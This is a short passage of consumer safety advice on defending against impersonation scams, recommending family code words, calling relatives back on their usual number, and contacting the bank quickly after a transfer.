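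Families can agree on a secret word, as the FBI recommends, though people forget such words or give them away under pressure. Calling the relative back on their usual number is better. A victim who has already sent money should call the bank first, because banks can sometimes recall or freeze a transfer in the first hours.
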